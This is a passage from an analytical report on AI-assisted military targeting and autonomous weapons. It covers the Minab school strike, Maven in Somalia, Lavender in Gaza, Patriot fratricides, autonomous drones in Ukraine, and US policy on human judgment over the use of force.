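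| Who gave the figure | People killed at the school | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | At least 156, about 120 of them children | YAC News and Global Issues |
| Iranian state media | 168, most of them children | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 adults | Egypt Independent |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | 150 students | The Times of Israel |
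| UN human rights experts | At least 175 | United Nations |

The two versions of the Iranian figure suggest that someone confused the number of children with the total. There is no final count for Minab, but the mission's figure is probably the best available, because it comes from a later investigation that used interviews, satellite images and munitions analysis. It also agrees with the mission's count of at least 178 deaths in two American strikes that day, since the other strike killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

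### Why the missile hit a school

The outdated record was probably decisive, because a planner who knew the building was a school would have had no military reason to select it. But large databases always contain old records, so an army has to assume that some of its targets have changed. The failure is harder to excuse because American intelligence analysts had seen the changes and their information did not reach the people who chose the targets.

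The software's role is less clear. According to Chennamkulath, the officials listed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems among the failures, along with outdated intelligence and the wrong classification of the site. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the strike probably resulted from an intelligence error on the target list. None of these accounts claims that a vision model mistook the school for a naval building, and a clerk working from paper files could also have misclassified it.

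Maven may still have made the error more dangerous by letting staff process more records than they could verify. A team that prepares 20 targets a day by hand has some chance of noticing that one record is ten years old. If software lets the same team prepare 200, a wrong record is more likely to reach the commander unexamined. But software also produced the alerts about old intelligence, and if CNN's sources are right, officers chose to bypass those alerts when they would have done better to heed them.

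The pace of war probably did not force them to. A naval base does not move, and planners had weeks. Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 records needed checking and that each took half an hour, long enough to compare the label with a recent satellite image and look the place up online. Ten analysts could finish those 250 hours of work in a little over three eight-hour days. Even if each check took three times as long, 20 analysts would need only about five days.

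Human approval could have helped only if the person approving the strike had looked beyond the record. Another officer who saw the same coordinates and label would probably have approved it too. Even an estimate of civilian harm, which is meant to protect people near a target, may have started from the assumption that the building was military. If so, it would have counted few children or none.

*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The error in the target record was years old, so the cuts did not cause it. They may have removed people who would have insisted on checking the record, but the officials' accounts of the inquiry don't establish that.

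The cuts could do more damage to what the military learns afterwards. Without good records of past harm, it cannot calculate how often its proposed targets are wrong. An AI assistant may help staff handle a backlog of reports, but if it relies on the same databases as the targeting software, it could reject a true report of civilian deaths because they still list the site as military.

### Law and the hearing in Congress

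Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. This argument is strong on the known facts, because feasibility depends on the time and information available, and the planners appear to have had both. The case requires no difficult judgement about proportionality, since a school in ordinary use is not a lawful target however few people are inside.

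The UN mission went further and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. That standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and the report is not legally binding. The finding is hard to reconcile with Heller's view that an honest mistake, even a grossly negligent one, rules out a war crime. The mission called the school clearly identifiable. If officials knew that their intelligence was unreliable and attacked anyway, their mistake looks more like recklessness. A court would need to know who saw the warnings, which the unpublished inquiry might reveal. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings.

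At a hearing in Congress on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. They were concerned that AI leaves people less time to intervene as it does more of the work of identifying and recommending targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Critics see this danger in software that recommends targets as well as in weapons that select their own.

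The Minab strike supports the witnesses' main point, though approval may have failed there for a reason other than lack of time. The weapon was an ordinary cruise missile, so a rule covering only autonomous weapons would not have applied.

### Somalia before and after Maven

One disaster cannot show whether software such as Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars' records of alleged American strikes to compare the two years before Maven's computer vision reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Maven's models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The last row of the table is derived from the counts in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

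| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 39 deaths per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

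The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 of 64 before Maven to about 31 of 153 afterwards, based on rounded figures. That rise could easily be due to chance, because a difference at least this large would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

Looser rules for strikes are another possible explanation. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the requirement of near certainty that strikes there would not harm civilians. This could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. The change took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the earlier period includes months under both the old and new rules. Comparing only those nine months with the period after December would better separate the effects of Maven from those of the looser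 rules, but it would leave few strikes to count.

The public also doesn't know which strikes used Maven. The Pentagon rarely discloses this, and Shabibi concedes that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible". If Maven contributed to only ten of the 153 strikes, the comparison barely measures Maven's effect. If it contributed to all of them, it may have helped cause the increase by finding more targets, even if each attack was as careful as before.

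The analysis therefore provides no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, which is Shabibi's main conclusion. Nor do the data show that Maven increased deaths, though the headline's "Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose" invites that reading. They cannot rule out a benefit either. If the looser rules alone would have raised the toll to 70 deaths per 100 strikes, Maven would have saved lives by bringing it down to 52. If the rules alone would have raised it only to 45, Maven would have made matters worse.

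To decide between them, investigators would need a list of strikes with and without Maven, under the same rules and against similar targets, which the Pentagon could compile. Manson quotes Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, describing Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time. That made it a poor place to learn whether new software protects civilians.

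### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza led to more detailed allegations about how people review a machine's recommendations. Much of the public evidence comes from articles that the journalist Yuval Abraham wrote for +972 Magazine and Local Call in November 2023 and April 2024. The articles describe two software systems, the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected fighters.

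The Gospel greatly increased the number of targets the Israeli army produced. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that the system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to Abraham. The software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army trained it on data about known fighters, and people scored higher if they shared features with those fighters, such as being in the same chat group or changing phones often. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

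According to the officers, about two weeks into the war staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that roughly 90 percent had links to an armed group. The army then approved wider use of the list. If the same rate held throughout, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such link. But the rate may not have held, because officers chose the score above which a person became a target and sometimes lowered it when commanders wanted more names. A lower threshold normally brings in more doubtful cases, so the 90 percent figure applies only to the list that staff sampled. The sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of fighters, and people who shared a fighter's name.

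One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The check could catch the error if a fighter's phone had passed to a woman, but not if it had passed to his brother.

This differs from automation bias because, according to the officers, the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong and decided that a very short review was enough. In the Israeli experiments described earlier, people were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from software. Such caution helps little when an officer's orders allow 20 seconds and do not require him to look at the underlying intelligence.

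People in the army also set limits on civilian deaths in advance, as Schmitt had proposed. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior fighter, and that it sometimes permitted more than 100 for a senior commander. But a limit based on rank is the same whether a fighter is preparing an attack or asleep at home, even though killing him in the first case may bring a much larger military advantage.

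A high limit on bystander deaths and a known rate of misidentified targets do more harm together than either does alone. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes, each expected to kill 15 bystanders, and 10 of the people targeted are not fighters. Those 10 strikes would be expected to kill 150 bystanders as well as the 10 misidentified people, with no military advantage to weigh against the deaths. An officer who checked only that each strike stayed under the limit would find nothing wrong with them.

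The estimate of bystanders could be badly wrong. Abraham's sources said that the army often relied on software that took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of residents who appeared to have left the neighbourhood. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house that normally held ten people counted as five. But families tend to stay or leave together, so the house might be empty, or it might hold all ten residents and another family that had fled from elsewhere. An average that was accurate for a whole district could therefore be wrong for nearly every house in it.

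The army denied the central allegations. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person was a terrorist, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

Part of this dispute is about wording, since software that cross-references sources can also produce a score, and an army can call the result a database. The disagreement about independent examination matters more, because the two accounts cannot both be true of the same targets. The rules may have required a full examination while officers under pressure did much less, or practice may have varied between units and from month to month.

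Later reporting has supported the allegations about permitted deaths more than those about Lavender's accuracy. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after that day's Hamas attack, but said its methods remained lawful. The claims of a 10 percent error rate and 20-second reviews rest mainly on what anonymous officers said. Some of these officers had reason to regret their part in the war, but they also knew the system from the inside.

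In August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported figures from a classified Israeli intelligence database. In May of that year the database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, which was about 17 percent of the roughly 53,000 deaths Gaza's health authorities had counted. The list would miss fighters the army could not name, and the army disputed the figures. Even if they are right, they reflect the combined effects of software, bombs, rules and population density, so they don't measure how often Lavender picked the wrong person.

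### What a person's approval adds

At Minab, a recent satellite image would have been enough for an approver to catch the error. In Gaza, an analyst might have had to find out who was now using a phone, which takes longer but is ordinary intelligence work. Either army could have barred officers from approving a target until the system held a recent image or a second source. That requirement would have excluded some targets, mostly those the army knew least about.

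In one sense people did control these systems, because commanders decided how old a record could be, how many names the list should hold and how many civilians an attack could kill. Those decisions left little for the officer reviewing an individual target to judge. Requiring someone to approve each strike does not govern what commanders decide, and it may even protect them from blame, because the officer's name is on the approval.

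Outsiders cannot easily tell how often human approval catches wrong targets, because the public rarely learns about rejected ones. Supervisors in the Iran campaign may have caught 50 wrong targets and missed only the school, or they may have caught none. To find out, outsiders would need the number of proposals and rejections, and some independent check of a sample.

The software also did not surpass its supervisors at the tasks that went wrong. American analysts had noticed that the site at Minab had changed, but the targeting database was out of date. In Gaza, staff could find Lavender's mistakes when they had time to check a sample. Better use of what people already knew would have prevented much of the harm, and more capable machines would not necessarily make the failure to use it worse. A system that compared every stored record with the latest satellite image might have found the playground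 in seconds and removed the school from the list.

But if that system made a mistake of its own, there might be no analyst elsewhere in the building who knew the right answer. The mistake might depend on a pattern in a month of calls and video that nobody could check before the attack. The closest case here is Barisha, where Maven detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. Even there, it surpassed them only at detection, and a commander still had to judge what three men were doing on that road.

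## The record of war: weapons that select their own targets

Armies have long let machines decide when to fire in air defence, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to work through every step of an interception. The American Patriot system, in service since the 1980s, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects, but an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless an operator stops it. In both modes, an operator can abort the interceptor in flight.

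The psychologist John Hawley worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are much more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but they needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Its apparent success made the Army complacent. Hawley warned colleagues in 1992 to be cautious with it, but this had no effect.

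### Two friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria for this class were broad enough to fit a descending jet because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery had no codes loaded for a second means of identification.

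The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. The British board of inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to engage early and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment had also not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew knew little about other aircraft in the area. The computer in effect recommended the target and people made the final decision, with time to veto it but no independent information on which to base a veto.

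After this, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. In Hawley's account, the interceptor found no missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead. Commanders had added a human check to the system, but the officer either did not know or did not remember that the order would let it fire.

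The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and stopped at least eight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, and Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. But those two made up 18 percent of the 11 targets that American batteries fired on, because real targets were rare, as in the earlier example of the rocket lorries.

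*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of tests had already shown that Patriot's computer misclassified aircraft, but this information never reached operator training. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for its "rote drills" and thought Patriot too lethal for crews with so little preparation. An Army briefing from July 2003, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), recommended manual operation and urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units", which probably meant batteries cut off from headquarters, like the one that hit the Tornado.

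After the second incident, the Air Force allowed Patriot to fire only with its specific authorisation. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can request permission, and notes that luckily no more came. The Army later added oversight to its firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But as of 2017, Hawley thought training was still too short, and argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. One general described supervising such a system as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubted that people can do it reliably.

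Patriot's errors show that a supervisor can fail to stop a machine even when its judgement is not superhuman. The errors came from hand-written rules, so they are not evidence about learning systems as such.

### How jamming cuts the operator out

People gave up control in air defence because they were too slow, whereas in Ukraine the main reason is that they cannot stay in contact with the weapon. The operator of a small attack drone steers it by watching video from its camera, and both the video and the steering commands travel by radio. A jammer near the target drowns out those signals with noise, and the drone is most exposed to the jamming as it closes in.

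Onboard vision gets around this in a few steps:

1. The operator flies the drone until the target is in view, then marks it on the screen.
2. Software on the drone finds the marked object again in each new video frame.
3. It steers to keep the object in the right part of the picture.
4. If jamming cuts the link, the drone carries on, because it no longer needs commands.

Ukrainian drones do this over the last few hundred metres, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the range of target recognition has improved from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

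If a drone starts guiding itself further from its target, jamming is less useful, but there is more time in which nobody can stop the attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and 2 kilometres in 72 seconds. In 72 seconds a soldier can surrender, or a family can walk up to a targeted lorry. The target also looks smaller from further away, so the operator may depend on the software to identify it.

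A drone that searches for its own target goes a step further. The table compares the two designs.

| | Drone that follows a marked target | Drone that searches for a target |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the object to attack | The operator, from live video | Software, from categories it has learned |
| What the operator knows when giving the last command | Which vehicle or person the drone should hit | The area and the types of target |
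| What the software must do | Follow one object | Find objects, classify them and choose one |
| Typical error | It loses the object, or switches to another that passes in front | It attacks the wrong kind of object |

Only the second is an autonomous weapon as defined here. Both can use much the same camera and computer, so an army that has bought the first may need little more than new software to get the second.

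### What each side has fielded

Drones that follow a marked target are in wide use. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that both sides have so far used machine vision at scale only for this last stage of an attack. Nobody has published a reliable count of these drones. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law reportedly sells a guidance module for about $50, and more than 30 military formations reportedly use it, but a formation might have ten modules or thousands.

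Success rates need similar care. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed. If pilots flying by hand hit 20 percent of the time, that would mean 60 to 80 percent. The multiple must be smaller where there is little jamming and pilots already hit half the time, since tripling that rate would exceed 100 percent. Success here means reaching the target, so the figure doesn't measure whether the target was lawful. Euromaidan Press reported a trial of Ukraine's Bulava drone in which all five launches hit despite heavy jamming. A drone that hits only 55 percent of the time would still hit all five times in about one in 20 such trials.

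There is less evidence of drones that search for their own targets. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that the country's armed forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza noted in August 2026 that there were no reports of deaths from these tests.

Russia appears to have gone further in combat. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes an attack drone called the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who took it apart found a computer powerful enough for recognition software but no equipment for an operator to control the drone. In combat, these drones have picked their own targets and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. A timeline in Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* records one interception near Pokrovsk in October 2025. It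 also lists a newer drone, the Geran-4, which it describes as finding and striking targets by itself.

Finding a computer in a weapon's wreckage does not prove that the weapon selects targets. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars, in a new Russian cruise missile. Such a missile could use the computer only to stay on course, by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. The software on the computer is better evidence, and investigators have read such software in at least one case.

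### Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times that it crashed into a wall and exploded, killing two men and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away. Ruberry (2026) writes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

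According to Meduza, the drone was one of about six flying together, none of which transmitted radio signals, and the Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The unencrypted computer held pictures of the terrain for navigation and code that, investigators said, listed the types of object the drone was trained to attack. They concluded that an operator had sent the drone to the station, where it was to pick its final target, such as a propane tank.

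There is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone. It is somewhat less certain that the drone was choosing a target. A drone without a radio could also fly to fixed coordinates, and the public knows about the code only from the Ukrainian side. The Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper did not show the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the photographs were its products.

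If the investigators are right, these people died because the drone failed to get around a building, not because its recognition software mistook a person for a tank. A more accurate recognition system would not have helped. Nor would it have made the attack lawful if the station was an ordinary civilian one, since a person had chosen it as the target. But an operator with live video might have seen people running and steered away.

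### Older and weaker reports

In June 2026 the Ukrainian developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi described an earlier drone attack. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, reports that about two years before, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They killed two Russian soldiers. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, adds that the drones lost contact with their operator after reaching the area, then searched and attacked on their own. Kokhanovskyi said destroyed vehicles and dead soldiers were found there afterwards.

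The account is plausible, since the technology existed, but it rests on the word of a developer who may benefit from the publicity. Finding bodies in an area that was under attack also doesn't show which weapon killed them. If the account is true, the test was legally troubling, because drones ordered to destroy everything cannot spare a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender.

The best-known case, from Libya, is weaker evidence still. Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* describes a UN experts' report as suggesting that a drone from the Turkish company STM hunted fighters loyal to the general Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The experts wrote that such drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but they did not establish that any drone had chosen a target in that mode or killed anyone. STM has said that an operator must order each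 attack. The case therefore shows little more than that a weapon with this reported ability was in a war zone.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists at the November 2026 talks said drones able to strike independently had been deployed in "select instances" but not widely. This fits the public evidence fairly well, though campaigners have reasons to stress both points, since a ban is urgent if the drones are already in use and still seems achievable if that use is limited. "Select instances" may slightly understate Russia's use, as Ukraine accuses Russia of testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May and launching them in waves. The statement covers armed drones but not missile defences, which have fired automatically for decades.

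President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

### Do these weapons keep learning in combat?

There is no public evidence that any fielded weapon changes its own model during combat. The Zaporizhzhia drone reportedly relied on earlier training. CSIS notes that recognition models need continuous updates with real data as the enemy improves its camouflage, but engineers can make those updates away from the front. Сизов reports that one American company has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to its library for training military models.

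There are practical reasons to train drones away from the battlefield. A drone that destroys itself when it hits its target also destroys anything it learned from the attack. Without a radio, it can't pass its experience on to other drones. Someone also has to label what the camera saw, because a drone that treated its own guesses as correct answers would reinforce its mistakes. Reusable drones could avoid the first two problems by returning to base. Secret programmes may exist, but the public record so far shows no weapon that rewrites itself in the field, which is the hardest case in the legal debate.

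If engineers release a new model every week, each one needs about 600 error-free trials of its own to show an error rate below 0.5 percent. Units that skip an update will also be flying an older version of what looks like the same drone.

### Limits on area, time and target type

A commander can keep some control over a drone that searches for its own targets, without approving each attack, by limiting where it searches, for how long, and what it looks for. Boulanin and colleagues hold that the law requires the user of an autonomous weapon to be reasonably certain about its effects. They add that such limits do not depend on a particular technology, so they can also apply to future weapons.

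Suppose one civilian lorry an hour passes through each square kilometre of a district, and a drone's software mistakes 5 percent of such lorries for rocket lorries.

| Limits | Civilian lorries the drone meets | Lorries it wrongly flags, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 square kilometres for two hours | 8 | 0.4 |
| 1 square kilometre for half an hour | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The tighter limits cut the risk by a factor of 16 without better software or a supervisor who can keep up with it. But they also make the drone less likely to find a real target, so commanders have a reason to loosen them. And because the limits apply to each drone separately, an army that sends out 100 drones under them should still expect two or three wrongly flagged lorries, so somebody has to limit the total as well.

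Limits can also protect particular places. After the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British board thought the Tornado might have flown a different route if planners had considered where the batteries were. A route outside the missiles' reach would have saved its crew without anyone having to make the right decision in one minute.

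Limits on time, area and target type each depend on a different part of the weapon. A time limit is the easiest to enforce, because a clock works without a radio and the battery eventually runs out. An area limit depends on navigation, so if jamming or a poor match with stored terrain images puts a drone's estimate of its position off by two kilometres, the permitted area shifts by two kilometres too. A limit on target type depends on the same recognition software whose mistakes it is supposed to contain. Patriot crews were allowed to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, but that limit did not protect an aircraft that the computer had classified as one.

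Target types differ in how much harm a mistake can do. Few civilian objects move like a ballistic missile or transmit like a military radar. But in any town most lorries and people are civilian, so no limit on type can make up for a badly chosen area. At Zaporizhzhia the limits may have been narrow, one petrol station and one kind of tank, but they sent the drone to a place where civilians were likely to be.

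Boulanin and colleagues also list deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms. An army could program a drone to land or turn back if it loses the link to its operator, which would stop it from attacking when nobody can veto the attack. But the enemy could then stop the drone with a jammer, so an army that adopted onboard guidance to resist jamming will be reluctant to use this safeguard. The army could still require the drone to turn back in towns and let it continue over trenches and open fields, though soldiers there who tried to surrender would depend on the software to recognise it.

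## State practice: what governments require and what they have agreed

An army that programs its drones to turn back when they lose their radio link accepts a disadvantage against an enemy whose drones fly on. Every form of human control that slows attacks or means fewer targets are hit raises the same problem. This affects both the rules governments set for their own forces and those they will accept in a treaty.

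### Why rivalry works against human review

Suppose two equally strong armies are at war, and each can either keep a human review of every target or drop it and strike sooner. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one drops its review, its chance rises to 65 percent. But dropping the review leads to more wrongful strikes, and each government counts that harm as equal to losing 5 percentage points from its chance of winning. The table shows the result for one army, using these invented figures.

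| | The enemy keeps its review | The enemy drops its review |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the review | 50 | 35 |
| Drop the review | 60 | 45 |

The army scores 10 points more by dropping its review, whatever the enemy does. The enemy reasons the same way, so both drop their reviews and score 45 instead of the 50 they would have had by keeping them. In this prisoner's dilemma, neither army gains an advantage over the other and more civilians die.

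The dilemma disappears if review barely lowers an army's chance of winning. If dropping it raised that chance by only 3 percentage points, each army would do better to keep it, whatever the other did. An army has time for a 29-minute review before striking a naval base, but not before intercepting an incoming missile. Review can also stop an army from wasting a missile or shooting down its own aircraft, so governments may overestimate what they would gain by dropping it. Still, their choices depend on what they believe, and an army that cannot see its enemy's procedures may assume the enemy has dropped review.

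Even if two armies both promised to keep their reviews, each would struggle to check that the other was doing so. An army can use satellite images to count missile silos, but a drone that follows a marked target and one that searches for its own may differ only in their software, which can be replaced overnight. Records of past strikes could show who approved them, but few armies would let an enemy see how they choose targets.

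The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 dealt with rivalry by making its ban on exploding bullets mutual. It bound the parties only in wars among themselves, and the obligation ended if a state outside the agreement joined the fighting, so no party had to face exploding bullets while barred from using them. The parties also gave up very little, since an ordinary bullet already put a soldier out of action. A drone that keeps working when the enemy jams it is worth much more to an army than an exploding bullet was.

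### Strategic pressure and military necessity

This pressure is not military necessity in the legal sense, even if officials call it a necessity, because military necessity never permits force that the law otherwise forbids. Fear of falling behind a rival may be a good reason to buy faster weapons, but it cannot make an attack lawful. A government that claimed it could skip verifying targets because its enemy does would revive *Kriegsräson*, the doctrine that the post-war trials rejected.

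Lack of time affects what the law requires, because precautions only have to be feasible. A crew with 20 seconds before a missile lands cannot do what a planner with three weeks can. But armies sometimes create the shortage themselves. A commander who launches a drone without a radio makes it impossible for anyone to veto its strike. It would be strange if this removed the duty to spare civilians, so the more sensible reading is that the duty applies earlier, when the commander decides whether to launch the drone there, or when the government decides whether to buy it.

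### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human ..." over the use of force. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected.

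The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper, the US government called it a flexible term and said that no fixed level of judgment suits every situation. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. But "judgment" doesn't mean control of the weapon, so they need not steer it or approve each target. Of the four legal standards described earlier, this is closest to Schuller's.

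Some flexibility makes sense, since defending a ship from missiles and searching a town for lorries need different arrangements. But nobody can use the phrase to show that a particular arrangement falls short, because the directive sets no minimum for the time an officer must have, the information on the screen, or the share of the machine's errors that a reviewer must catch. It therefore gives no way to tell whether an officer with 20 seconds and a number on the screen is exercising an appropriate level of judgement or none.

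Other parts of the directive are more exact. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or stop or ask an operator for further input. Its displays must be easy for trained operators to understand. If the system's behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, testers must evaluate it again. This comes close to banning weapons that keep learning during a mission, because nobody can retest them until the mission is over.

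Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need, though Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver. The directive does not prohibit any type of weapon outright. It does not cover mines or, as DiNapoli found, software that only recommends targets.

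The directive is a policy, not a statute, so the department that wrote it can rewrite it. The department only has to notify Congress of the change within 30 days.

### The Senate committee's text

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to put many of these requirements into law in its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the provisions, which mostly follow a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted them. The committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI.

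The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds conditions that a court or an inspector could check.

| Requirement | What it could achieve | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the system | It would probably exclude drones with no radio, like those that investigators examined in Zaporizhzhia | How many weapons one person may supervise |
| People can intervene, end the attack or take manual control | A veto | Whether they have time to use it |
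| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | A basis for the veto | Whether any of the data comes from outside the machine |
| The system keeps records of target-selection data and logic | Investigators could recover the image, the label and the score | What counts as the "logic" of a neural network |
| Testers try the system in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies | The directive's standard would become law | Whether the testers have enough staff |
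| The Pentagon keeps a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Someone could calculate error rates | How much of it the public would see |
| No use of AI in a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | A person must make the final decision | AI could still recommend nuclear targets |

The repository may be the most useful of these, because outsiders rarely learn about the wrong targets that supervisors catch. They could learn about some of them from a record of near misses, if officers report these incidents and the repository covers recommendation systems as well as weapons.

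The testing requirement may be harder to meet. It would add to the work of the Pentagon's office for operational testing, while the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

The nuclear ban covers the decision to launch but not the steps before it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee did not include that ban. A president could therefore make the final decision personally after software has drawn up the options. The experiments on supervisors suggest this matters, because people rely heavily on a machine's advice when they have no other information and cannot check it.

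The draft binds nobody until both houses of Congress pass the bill and the president signs it, and the final version may differ. The bill apparently had not become law by the end of November. The draft would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, but a Pentagon memo of 30 November still allowed for the possibility that Congress would not legislate for one.

### Orders to go faster

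The president was pushing in a different direction. On 8 June, two days before the committee finished its draft, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that he was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The Washington Post reported in September that a June national security memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to update its rules on autonomous weapons. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarised the Post's article, and its reporter 谭 (2026) wrote in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* that the government had not published a new version by late September.

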